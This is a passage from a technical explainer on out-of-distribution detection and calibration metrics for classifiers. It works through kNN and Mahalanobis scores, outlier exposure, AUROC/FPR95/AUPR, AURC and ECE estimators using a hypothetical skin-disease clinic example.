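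The *k-nearest-neighbour* score, from *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022), doesn't use class means at all. It works as follows:

1. Run the training photographs through the network, scale each list of features to length 1, and store the results.
2. Do the same for the new photograph, and compute its distance to every stored list.
3. Sort the distances and use the $k$th smallest as the anomaly score.

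If $z$ is the new photograph's scaled features and $z_{(k)}$ is its $k$th nearest neighbour, the score is

$$s_{k\text{NN}}(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

Setting $k$ above 1 protects against stray training examples. If the training data included one picture of impetigo labelled "eczema", a new picture of impetigo might lie very close to that one but still be far from its 50th nearest neighbour.

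The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of a class. The Mahalanobis score treats each class as a single cloud around its mean, which could go wrong if, say, eczema on light skin and eczema on dark skin formed two separate clusters. The mean would then lie between them, where there might be no training photographs, and the Mahalanobis score would rate an unfamiliar photograph there as typical eczema. The photograph's nearest neighbours would still be far away, so the nearest-neighbour score would rate it as unusual.

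The nearest-neighbour score is the only one of the five that needs data from individual training examples at test time. For the clinic, that means storing about 16 million numbers, or 66 megabytes at four bytes each. For ImageNet, it would mean more than 10 gigabytes. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, approximate search takes milliseconds even among billions of images. But Zhang and colleagues timed detectors on batches of 200 photographs and found that some methods, including nearest neighbours, can be orders of magnitude slower than MSP. They also warn that storing features makes a detector vulnerable to privacy attacks, which matters when the training examples come from patients.

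### How the five scores compare

Zhang and colleagues tested all five on the same networks. The figures are AUROC in percent, for near-OOD and far-OOD sets:

| Score | Needed besides the network | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Nothing | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Maximum logit | Nothing | 87.5 | 91.1 | 76.5 | 89.6 |
| Energy | Nothing | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
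| Mahalanobis | Class means and covariance | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| k nearest neighbours | Features of training examples | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |

Nearest neighbours performed best on CIFAR-10 but worse than all three logit scores on ImageNet's near-OOD sets. The maximum logit and energy beat MSP by more than four points on ImageNet's far-OOD sets, but the three performed almost equally on the near-OOD sets.

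The Mahalanobis score did little better than guessing on ImageNet's near-OOD sets. A variant called *relative Mahalanobis* subtracts from this score the input's distance to the overall mean of the training data, so that features unusual for every class count for less. It reached 77.0% on the same sets, slightly above all five scores in the table. Zhang and colleagues also found that it works much better on transformers, a newer type of network, than on ResNets. They found that the two methods that did best on ResNet-50 did significantly worse on transformers.

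The clinic therefore can't pick a score from a published ranking, especially one for a different network. But it can compute all five scores from a single pass of each photograph through its own network and compare them on the OOD photographs it has reserved for tuning.

### Training on outliers

Outlier exposure changes the classifier rather than the score. In the form that Li and colleagues give, the training loss is

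$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{ID}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{outliers}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\right]$$

The first term is the usual one, which rewards a high probability for the correct class. The second is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability on an outlier, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. With five classes, the second term is 1.61 if each class gets 20%. It is 4.13 for an outlier that the skin classifier calls eczema at 97%, with the logits 6, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0. Training therefore discourages confident answers on outliers, and afterwards the developers can use MSP as before.

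*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) claims that a network trained on example outliers can also detect kinds of outliers it has never seen. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, this training raised MSP's AUROC from 88.0% to 94.8% on near-OOD sets and from 90.7% to 96.0% on far-OOD sets. The results on CIFAR-100 depended more on how closely the training outliers resembled the test images.

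Liu and colleagues adapt outlier exposure to the energy score. They fine-tune the classifier with a penalty whenever an ID image has an energy above one limit or an outlier has an energy below another. On CIFAR-10, average FPR95 was 8.5% after ordinary outlier exposure and 3.3% after the energy version.

Outlier exposure can make a network less accurate on familiar objects that look different from those in its training images. Li and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with outlier exposure, using images from 597 other classes as outliers. They tested both under covariate shift, using corrupted copies of CIFAR-10 images and photographs of the same classes from two other collections. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy on these images by more than 10%. They attribute the drop to the training, which teaches the network to be unsure about a large and varied set of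 inputs. If the clinic used other hospitals' photographs of other diseases as outliers, the classifier might likewise become worse at recognising eczema in other hospitals' photographs.

Li and colleagues say that accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images also suffered significantly. Zhang and colleagues used the same outliers and found that it fell only from 95.1% to 94.6%, so the loss under covariate shift is more worrying. A developer who checked accuracy only on ordinary ID images could easily miss the loss under covariate shift.

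Another way to use outliers is to add a class for "none of these". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to that class because they resemble cups, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. An extra class in the skin classifier would probably work for conditions similar to its training examples, but a new disease that looked like eczema might still be classified as eczema.

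### The objection from Li and colleagues

Li and colleagues think better formulas can't fix logit and feature scores, because a detector should estimate whether an input came from a different source, and neither score does. Logit scores measure how uncertain the classifier is about which known label to give, and feature scores measure how unusual the features are. Both can therefore miss inputs from a different source, and can flag inputs from the usual source because the classifier is uncertain or the features are unusual.

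Their clearest example is the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, which produces overlapping features for cats and dogs. It classified the three classes with 95% accuracy, but using the Mahalanobis score to detect dogs gave an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. Logit scores can't recover information missing from the features, because the network computes the logits from those features.

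To see how common this is, they took features from four networks trained on ImageNet. For each OOD set, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images, then tested it on new images from the same sources. They call this classifier an "oracle" because a real detector wouldn't have the OOD images. It still couldn't fully separate the harder OOD sets, and they treat its remaining error as irreducible for any feature-based score.

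The oracle's score isn't a proven limit, because a linear classifier can only divide the features along a flat boundary. If the OOD features formed a ring around the ID features, it would fail, while distance from the centre would separate them perfectly. Li and colleagues describe the oracle as a proxy for the best possible score, and they didn't test nearest neighbours. But a linear classifier is powerful when there are hundreds or thousands of features, so its failure is a strong sign that the information is missing or hard to extract.

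Even when the features contain the right information, a detector may fail to use it. When Li and colleagues used the OOD images to pick the most useful combinations of features, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. In practice, nobody can choose these combinations in advance, because the best ones differ from one OOD set to another.

The logit scores had different problems. Their AUROC was only about 60% when separating OOD photographs from ImageNet photographs with several correct labels. They also did no better than chance on pictures of striped patterns, which belong to no ImageNet class but which networks often classified with high confidence. Over 14 networks and three OOD sets, MSP's average FPR95 was 66.5%, so it accepted about two-thirds of the OOD images.

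Li and colleagues found the same weakness in language. They tested a version of the language model BART that was trained on the Multi-NLI dataset to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate on ordinary test data. On sentence pairs from SNLI, which come from image captions, four logit scores had an FPR95 of 95.0% to 95.7%, where random guessing would give 95%. On QNLI, a dataset made from questions and Wikipedia text, the FPR95 values in their table range from 82.6% to 88.4%.

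The SNLI result is less bad than it looks because SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI. Its sentences are a covariate shift, and a user might well want the model to answer them. QNLI is a better test of new classes, since its task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The detectors did somewhat better on QNLI but still accepted more than four out of five inputs.

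Li and colleagues also reject several common remedies. Adding the Mahalanobis score to MSP helped on textures but gave no clear advantage on harder sets. They argue that measuring disagreement among several trained networks doesn't fix the problem either, because disagreement shrinks as ID data accumulates. With unlimited photographs of its five conditions, the clinic's networks would eventually agree with one another, even though they still hadn't been trained on impetigo.

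A more direct remedy is to model the ID data and flag whatever the model considers improbable. But by Bayes' rule, the odds that an input $x$ is OOD are

$$\frac{p(\text{OOD}\mid x)}{p(\text{ID}\mid x)} = \frac{p(x\mid\text{OOD})}{p(x\mid\text{ID})}\cdot\frac{p(\text{OOD})}{p(\text{ID})}$$

and a model of the ID data supplies only $p(x\mid\text{ID})$. In an example from Li and colleagues, ID inputs are numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, and OOD inputs are numbers from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that knows the ID curve perfectly flags numbers far from 0 in either direction, which works out to an AUROC of 85.5%. A detector that simply treats larger numbers as more anomalous gets 92.1%, because the OOD numbers tend to be larger.

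They saw the same conflict in ImageNet features. As they gradually replaced the Mahalanobis score's covariance matrix with one that treats every direction alike, the model fitted the ID data worse, but detection of new classes steadily improved.

### How far the objection goes

Calculating the exact probability that an input is out-of-distribution with Bayes' rule requires $p(x\mid\text{OOD})$, which nobody knows for a disease that nobody has photographed. Any detector that must work on such a disease therefore has to rely on a substitute for that probability. An anomaly score can be a useful substitute if enough unfamiliar inputs produce uncertain predictions or unusual features, just as a temperature reading helps nurses detect infection because infected patients often have a fever.

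How well new classes are detected depends on the network. Li and colleagues concede that extensive pre-training over many classes generally improves detection. A network that has learned to distinguish thousands of objects has more features that might separate a dog from a cat, even if its final task involves neither. In their comparison of 14 networks, ResNet-50 with the maximum logit accepted 80.4% of the new-class photographs in ImageNet-OOD, while the largest version of DINOv2 accepted 44.8%. If the clinic got results like DINOv2's on impetigo, a dermatologist would see about 55 of every 100 impetigo photographs and would also have to review 5% of the ordinary ones.

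That would still leave 45 patients with a wrong answer from the classifier. Li and colleagues found that the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 points below perfect even with the largest DINOv2 network, and none of the six practical scores they tried matched the oracle. Increasing scale reduced the error from overlapping features, but extremely slowly. They also caution that some of the best results in a wider comparison of 54 networks came from networks whose pre-training data had already included ImageNet-OOD's classes.

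The oracle could help the clinic decide what to work on. The developers could train a linear classifier to separate the features of impetigo from those of the five known conditions, then test it on photographs from other patients. If it succeeded where the anomaly scores failed, the features would contain the necessary information, and a better score might use it. If it failed too, changing the network would probably be better than trying more scoring formulas. For instance, the developers could start from a network with broader pre-training.

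## Measuring how well the scores separate out-of-distribution inputs

An anomaly score flags nothing until someone chooses a threshold, and a detector that does well at one threshold may do badly at another. Researchers usually report three numbers. AUROC and AUPR summarise every threshold at once, while FPR95 describes a single one. Nine photographs are enough to compute all three by hand. Suppose the skin classifier's detector gives these scores to five photographs of known conditions and four of impetigo:

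| Photographs | Anomaly scores |
|---|---|
| ID (known conditions) | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.60 |
| OOD (impetigo) | 0.25, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90 |

### AUROC

The AUROC is calculated by comparing the score of each OOD photograph with the score of each ID photograph, which makes 20 pairs. The OOD score of 0.25 is higher than three of the ID scores, 0.50 is higher than four, and 0.70 and 0.90 are each higher than all five. The OOD photograph therefore has the higher score in 17 of the 20 pairs, and the AUROC is 0.85, or 85%.

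A tie counts as half a win, as *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) spells out. With $m$ OOD scores $o_i$ and $n$ ID scores $d_j$,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{mn}\left(\#\{o_i > d_j\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\#\{o_i = d_j\}\right)$$

where # counts pairs.

Ties can badly degrade MSP. A computer rounds a confidence very close to 1 to exactly 1, so inputs with different logits get the same score. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, measured the effect on a transformer that classifies CIFAR-10. The AUROC for separating its right answers from its wrong ones by confidence was 94.9% when they computed the softmax with 64-bit numbers, 85.9% with the usual 32 bits and 69.3% with 16. They recommend using 64 bits or dividing the logits by a temperature before computing the softmax.

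AUROC stands for the area under the *receiver operating characteristic* curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags against the share of ID inputs that it flags, as the threshold falls. In the example, the detector flags half of the OOD photographs before it flags any ID ones, three-quarters before it flags a second ID photograph, and all of them before it flags a third. The area is $0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.75 + 0.6 \times 1 = 0.85$, the same as the share of pairs.

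### The two definitions of FPR95

FPR95 is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. Its value depends on which inputs count as positives, and papers differ on this.

If the ID inputs are the positives, the threshold must accept at least 95% of them. Four of the five is only 80%, so it must accept all five, including the one that scored 0.60. It then also accepts the impetigo photographs that scored 0.25 and 0.50, which are two of the four OOD inputs, so FPR95 is 50%.

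If the OOD inputs are the positives, the detector has to catch at least 95% of them, which here means all four. The threshold can then be no higher than 0.25. At that threshold, the detector also flags two of the five ID photographs, those scoring 0.30 and 0.60, so FPR95 is 40%.

Both versions are in current use. Rozumnyi and colleagues report the share of OOD images accepted, and *ProtoGCD* (2025), a paper on discovering new image classes, defines the metric the same way. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* and *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, report the share of ordinary inputs flagged. Zhang and colleagues also treat OOD inputs as the positives. According to *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023), papers that cite one another switch between the two versions without saying so.

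A reader can usually tell which version a paper uses from which class it calls positive or from what it applies the 95% to. If the 95% applies to ID inputs, the result is the share of OOD inputs missed, and if it applies to OOD inputs, the result is the share of ID inputs falsely flagged as OOD. Some papers give neither detail, so the reader has to check in the evaluation code whether the threshold is set from the ID scores or the OOD scores. A random detector's result can't be used to tell the versions apart, because it is about 95% in both.

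The version that accepts 95% of ID inputs is closer to what the clinic will do, because developers can set that threshold from their own photographs before they have seen any unfamiliar diseases. The other version needs OOD scores to set the threshold, so the threshold changes with each OOD set. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, object to changing the threshold this way because a detector in use has one threshold for all inputs.

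### AUPR

*Precision* is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, and *recall* is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags. AUPR is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. A common way to compute it is to lower the threshold until the detector flags each OOD input in turn, record the precision each time, and average the results.

In the example, the first two alarms (0.90 and 0.70) are both real, so the precision is 1 after each. When the detector catches the photograph at 0.50, it has raised four alarms, three of them real, so the precision is 0.75. When it catches the last out-of-distribution input at 0.25, it has raised six alarms, four of them real, so the precision is 0.667. The AUPR is the average of these four precisions, or 85.4%.

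Now suppose there were ten ID photographs at each of the five ID scores, for a total of 50. The detector is no better or worse than before, and the AUROC and both versions of FPR95 stay the same. But the last two precisions fall to 3/13 and 4/24, which lowers the AUPR to 59.9%.

A random detector's AUPR is about equal to the share of OOD inputs in the test, because on average that share of its alarms is correct. The share was 44.4% with nine photographs and is 7.4% with 54. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* tests with one OOD input for every five ID inputs, while *ProtoGCD* uses equal numbers, so a random detector would score about 16.7% in the first paper and 50% in the second. An AUPR of 50% is therefore well above chance in the first but no better than chance in the second.

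The baseline can vary even within a benchmark. Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet benchmark has 45,000 ID test images and two near-OOD sets, of 49,000 and 5,879 images. With all the images used and OOD inputs as the positives, a random detector gets an AUPR of 52.1% on the larger set and 11.6% on the smaller. An average of the two AUPRs is hard to interpret, so a paper that reports AUPR should also give the numbers of ID and OOD inputs and name the positive class. With ID photographs as the positives, the AUPR of the original nine is 90.3%.

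AUPR adds information to AUROC because it depends heavily on the inputs with the highest scores. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* compared MSP with an extra branch of the network trained to estimate confidence. The branch had the better AUROC (86.9% against 84.4%) and raised fewer false alarms when catching 95% of OOD inputs, but its AUPR was lower (48.6% against 51.9%). It probably ranked more in-distribution images among the most anomalous. Those errors matter more than the AUROC if a dermatologist only has time to look at the top few photographs each day.

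### When anomalies are rare

Unfamiliar diseases will probably be much rarer in the clinic than in any benchmark. Suppose the clinic receives 10,000 photographs, 100 (1%) of them OOD. A detector that catches 95% of the OOD photographs and flags 20% of the ID ones would raise 95 real alarms and 1,980 false ones. Only 4.6% of the 2,075 alarms would be real, so a dermatologist would look at about 22 flagged photographs to find one unfamiliar disease.

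In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs is OOD and the detector flags a share $r$ of those and a share $f$ of ID inputs, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

For the same detector, with $r = 0.95$ and $f = 0.20$, the precision depends on the mixture:

| Share of inputs that are OOD | Alarms that are real | AUPR of a random detector |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82.6% | 50% |
| 16.7% (one OOD to five ID) | 48.7% | 16.7% |
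| 1% | 4.6% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

When 1% of the photographs are OOD, a detector that catches 95% of them would have to flag fewer than 1% of ID photographs for half of its alarms to be real. The usual threshold, which accepts 95% of ID photographs, raises 495 false alarms among the 9,900 ID photographs, so even a detector that caught all 100 OOD photographs would have a precision of only 16.8%.

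Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed case. But the clinic can't calculate the precision from a published AUPR. It needs the two rates, $r$ and $f$, at a threshold it might use, and a guess at $\pi$.

### What AUROC hides

AUROC includes performance at thresholds that nobody would choose. In the nine-photograph example, 0.60 of the 0.85 comes from the part of the curve where the detector flags at least 40% of ID photographs. At those thresholds, a clinic would send at least 40% of its ordinary patients to a specialist, so it would have little use for the classifier.

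Two detectors can therefore have the same AUROC and behave completely differently. These two are invented:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Where OOD inputs score | 85% of them above every ID input, 15% below every ID input | All of them above 85% of ID inputs and below the other 15% |
| AUROC | 85% | 85% |
| OOD inputs accepted when it accepts 95% of ID inputs | 15% | 100% |
| ID inputs flagged when it catches 95% of OOD inputs | 100% | 15% |

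Detector A is much better for a clinic that can review only 5% of its ordinary photographs, because B would miss every unfamiliar disease at that limit. If the clinic can review 15% and must not miss any unfamiliar disease, B is much better. The two versions of FPR95 also rank the detectors in opposite orders, so mixing up the versions could lead someone to buy the wrong detector.

Real results are rarely this extreme, but Rozumnyi and colleagues have a milder case. On their own set, the network EVA02-L had a best AUROC of 84.2%, slightly above the 83.3% it had on an older set called IN1k-OOD. Yet it accepted at least 65.0% of the OOD images in the first set and 48.2% in the second, at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. (Each figure is the best of 21 detectors, so the AUROC and the acceptance rate come from different ones.)

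AUROC can help identify the best detector. *OOD-RL-Bench* introduced nine kinds of anomaly, and for eight of them the detector with the highest AUROC also raised the fewest false alarms when catching 95% of anomalies. So AUROC may be good enough for a first comparison of scoring formulas, but it shouldn't be the only metric used to decide whether to use one.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues make a different criticism, which also applies to FPR95 and AUPR. These metrics all measure how much the ID and OOD scores overlap, but not how far apart they are. For example, one detector might score every ID input near 0 and every OOD input near 1, while another scores ID inputs just below 0.5 and OOD inputs just above it. Both have an AUROC of 100%, but only the second makes many errors if the threshold is slightly off. Their alternative metric, AUTC, applies to scores between 0 and 1 and averages the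 share of ID inputs flagged and the share of OOD inputs missed over all thresholds. A lower AUTC is better.

For scores in that range, the definition reduces to

$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1 - (\bar{o} - \bar{d})}{2}$$

where $\bar{o}$ and $\bar{d}$ are the mean OOD and ID scores. The nine photographs have means of 0.5875 and 0.25, so the AUTC is 0.331. If the developers squared every score, the detector could make exactly the same decisions as before, with squared thresholds, but the AUTC would rise to 0.349. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity to rescaling, and I think it's a serious weakness for comparing detectors whose scores have different scales. Their worry about misplaced thresholds is still a good one. The clinic can address it more directly by checking how much both error rates change when it moves the threshold a little.

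### Results for each OOD set, with their sampling error

Papers often average their results over several OOD sets, and the average can conceal a set on which the detector fails. Hendrycks and colleagues, in their study of pre-training, report only averages over sets as different as random noise and photographs of scenes. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues give each set its own column. They tested two detectors trained on CIFAR-10: ODIN, a refinement of MSP, and SNGP, which changes the network so that unfamiliar inputs stay far from familiar ones. "Missed" is the share of OOD images accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images:

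| OOD set | ODIN, AUROC | ODIN, missed | SNGP, AUROC | SNGP, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet (objects) | 99.1% | 4.3% | 97.4% | 14.1% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 97.9% | 11.4% | 99.1% | 5.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 89.9% | 50.9% | 99.1% | 5.0% |
| Mean | 95.6% | 22.2% | 98.5% | 8.0% |

ODIN missed half of the house-number images despite its high mean AUROC of 95.6%. The means also don't show that ODIN was the better detector on Tiny ImageNet.

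Each row needs a margin of error too. Suppose the clinic sets one threshold on its held-out ID photographs and gets these invented results:

| OOD set | Photographs | Missed | Share missed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impetigo | 150 | 45 | 30% | 23% to 38% |
| Ringworm | 60 | 24 | 40% | 29% to 53% |
| No skin in the picture | 200 | 4 | 2% | 1% to 5% |

The intervals are calculated with Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions that still works when the proportion is close to zero. The intervals for impetigo and ringworm overlap a good deal, so the clinic has only weak evidence that ringworm is harder to detect. Pooling all 410 photographs would give a miss rate of 18%, less than half the rate for ringworm.

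The confidence interval for AUROC needs another method, because the pairs AUROC compares aren't independent. With 150 photographs of impetigo and 1,000 ID photographs there are 150,000 pairs, and a formula that treated them as separate observations would give a far too narrow interval. The usual solution is the *bootstrap*. The developers draw patients at random from each group, with replacement, until they have as many as the group contains, and recompute the AUROC on those patients' photographs. They repeat the draw and the calculation 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Drawing patients rather than photographs accounts for the similarity between photographs of the same rash.

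None of this accounts for random variation between training runs. Zhang and colleagues trained each CIFAR network three times and report the standard deviation across the runs. On CIFAR-10's near-OOD sets, the standard deviation in AUROC was 0.2 points for nearest neighbours but 2.4 points for the Mahalanobis score. MSP beat energy on those sets by less than half a point, which is about the size of energy's standard deviation, so the order of those two means very little. Developers who plan to fine-tune their classifier again every few months should measure this variation, because the next network may not match the one they tested.

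### Detecting errors instead of unfamiliar inputs

Jaeger and colleagues argue that most of this testing measures the wrong thing. The stated goal of OOD detection papers is usually to stop classifiers from failing silently, but their tests measure whether a detector can tell where an image came from. Suppose the skin classifier misclassifies a photograph of eczema as psoriasis. Flagging the photograph would prevent a wrong diagnosis, but it would lower the detector's AUROC because the photograph is in-distribution.

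They would instead test failure detection, meaning how well the scores catch the classifier's errors. An AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones is one possible measure, but a worse classifier can score higher on it, because adding easily detected errors raises the AUROC. They prefer the *area under the risk-coverage curve*, or AURC, which is the error rate among accepted inputs, averaged over all thresholds.

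Suppose the classifier's answers to five photographs, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Its error rate is 0 if it answers only the first photograph, 0 for the first two, 1/3 for the first three, 1/4 for the first four and 2/5 for all five. The AURC is the average of these five rates, 0.197. Swapping the third and fourth answers, so that both errors come last, lowers it to 0.13. That is the lowest AURC possible with two errors in five answers, so AURC depends on both the ranking and the accuracy.

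In one comparison, the better method depended on the metric. ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to estimate confidence, had a higher error-detection AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than averaging the predictions of 50 copies of the classifier, each with randomly chosen units removed. But averaging also made the classifier more accurate, and averaging had the better AURC on both datasets.

None of the tested methods beat plain softmax confidence (MSP) across all conditions. OOD methods did best on images that clearly belonged to new classes, and lost their advantage elsewhere. For example, with a transformer trained on CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis score had an AURC of 0.222 when the new classes came from Tiny ImageNet, compared with 0.255 for MSP (lower is better). When the images were unfamiliar subtypes of known classes, MSP did better, with 0.070 compared with 0.158 for Mahalanobis.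 MSP also came first at detecting errors in Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky's tests.

The argument is convincing when a classifier's mistakes are all about equally serious, but a single score for all errors can hide a detector's failure on unfamiliar diseases. At the clinic, 1% of 10,000 photographs show unfamiliar diseases, and the classifier gets 16% of the others wrong, which makes 1,584 errors on known conditions and 100 on unknown ones. A detector could miss all 100 of the unfamiliar cases and still catch 94% of the errors. Those 100 patients may also be the ones the clinic most needs to find, because the classifier can never diagnose them correctly, however much its accuracy improves.

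Jaeger and colleagues partly allow for this. When they test on new classes, they leave out the classifier's errors on familiar images because including them would dilute the result. They also accept that an OOD label makes sense for anomaly detection when there is no classification task. The clinic's developers could apply both ideas by separately reporting AURC on ordinary photographs and the miss rate for each unfamiliar disease.

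Detecting errors also differs from stating the right confidence. Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration*, call the separation between right and wrong answers "refinement" and measure it with an AUROC. They describe a tumour classifier that attaches 70% confidence to every "malignant" answer and 80% to every "benign" one. If the answers are right at those rates, its confidence is accurate. But a doctor with ten "malignant" results would expect about three to be wrong and couldn't tell which ones from the confidence scores.

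## Measuring whether stated confidence matches accuracy

To test calibration, developers need many predictions with similar confidence, so that they can count how many were right. Suppose the skin classifier's developers test it on 100 new photographs of the five known conditions, and the predictions happen to fall into three groups:

| Photographs | Confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
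|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 42 | 84% | +11 points |
| 30 | 75% | 21 | 70% | +5 points |
| 20 | 55% | 12 | 60% | −5 points |

Real confidences vary within a group, but giving every prediction in a group the same confidence keeps the arithmetic short.

### The reliability diagram

A *reliability diagram* plots each group's accuracy against its confidence. A perfectly calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal, where accuracy equals confidence. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, like the groups at 95% and 75% here, and points above it indicate underconfidence, like the group at 55%. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) traces the diagram back to tables of rain forecasts that a meteorologist published in 1920.

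Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, advises plotting each point at the group's average confidence rather than at the middle of its range. Suppose a group covers confidences from 90% to 100%, averages 99%, and has an accuracy of 97%. Plotting it at 95% would make it look underconfident when it is actually overconfident. Lane's example diagram also has error bars, which matter when some groups are small.

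### ECE and RMS calibration error

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap in the diagram, weighted by group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b \rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. The example gives $0.5 \times 0.11 + 0.3 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.080$, or 8 percentage points.

*RMS calibration error* squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root:

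$$\text{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,(\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b)^2}$$

In the example, RMS error is $\sqrt{0.0073}$, or 0.085. It is never smaller than ECE, and the difference is larger when the gaps are uneven. If confidence were 40 points too high on a tenth of the photographs and exactly right on the rest, ECE would be 4 points but RMS error would be 12.6. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) uses the squared version because very badly calibrated predictions tend to do more harm.

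The 6-point difference between the classifier's average confidence (81%) and its accuracy (75%) understates the problem, because the underconfidence at 55% offsets some of the overconfidence elsewhere. ECE prevents this cancellation between groups but not within them. If the developers merged the two smaller groups, the merged group would have an average confidence of 67% and an accuracy of 66%, and ECE would fall from 0.080 to 0.060 without any change in the classifier.

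### Noise in small groups

When a classifier is right 80% of the time, its accuracy on 20 predictions has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/20}$, or about 9 percentage points, so a measured accuracy of 70% or 90% would be unremarkable. In the example, the 5-point gap among the 20 photographs at 55% is therefore no evidence of underconfidence. The evidence of overconfidence at 95% is much stronger, because a classifier that was right 95% of the time would have only about a 0.3% chance of making eight or more errors in 50 photographs.

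Noise also raises ECE, because a chance deviation in either direction counts as a gap. On 20 photographs at 80% confidence, a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an average gap of 7 points. With the confidences and group sizes in the table, perfect calibration would still give an average ECE of 0.049, so the measured 0.080 is weaker evidence of miscalibration than it seems.

Roelofs and colleagues demonstrated this bias by simulating a perfectly calibrated classifier whose confidences followed the same distribution as those of a ResNet on CIFAR-10. They drew 200 predictions from it, computed the calibration error with 15 groups, and repeated this a million times. The method systematically reported large errors although the true error was zero. They found that the bias is worst for perfectly calibrated classifiers. This makes it harder to confirm that a correction has worked, because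 more of the measured error is noise as the classifier approaches perfect calibration.

The bootstrap shows how much a measured calibration error varies, but it doesn't remove the bias, since each resample is as small as the original test set. Lane describes a variant called *consistency resampling*, which redraws the confidences and then simulates right and wrong answers from an assumed relation between confidence and accuracy. If the developers assume perfect calibration, they can compare the measured ECE with the simulated ECEs, which result from noise alone.

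### Drawing the groups

According to Roelofs and colleagues, the most popular way to compute ECE uses 15 groups that each cover an equal range of confidence. This works poorly for neural networks because they tend to give most predictions a confidence near 100%, so one group holds most of the data while others have only a handful of predictions. The skin classifier would also always leave the three lowest groups empty, because it has five classes and its confidence can't be below 20%.

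The alternative is to sort the predictions by confidence and put an equal number in each group. Hendrycks and colleagues used groups of 100 in their study of pre-training, which would give the clinic ten groups from its 1,000 test photographs. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, equal-count groups gave more accurate estimates than equal-width ones for every method that used groups. But if low-confidence predictions are rare, a single group may span confidences from 30% to 70%, and opposite errors inside it can cancel out.

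The number of groups also affects the result. In *Calibrate* (2022), the reliability diagram of a breast-cancer classifier changed greatly when the number of groups went from eight to ten. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved that, with unlimited data, grouping can hide calibration error but never add to it. A classifier with a calibration error of at least 0.49 can appear perfectly calibrated. They also measured an ImageNet classifier after correcting its confidence with a standard method. Its calibration error appeared to be about 2% with 15 groups, but finer groups suggested that it was at least twice that.

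More groups aren't always better, because with limited data each one becomes noisier. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of groups grows with the size of the test set. Their method starts with two groups and adds one at a time, stopping before any group has lower accuracy than the group below it in confidence. This assumes that true accuracy rises with confidence, so any dip must be noise.

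They then checked whether the choice of estimator affects practical decisions. For ten networks, they used each estimator to choose among three ways of correcting confidence. The standard estimator picked the best way for three of the networks and theirs picked it for seven. (They judged which was best from curves fitted to the data, since nobody knows the true calibration error of a real network.)

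### Estimators that reduce the bias

A *debiased* estimator subtracts the squared gap that noise would be expected to produce. Kumar and colleagues take this estimator from meteorology:

$$\widehat{\text{RMS}^2} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left[(\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b)^2 - \frac{\text{acc}_b(1-\text{acc}_b)}{n_b - 1}\right]$$

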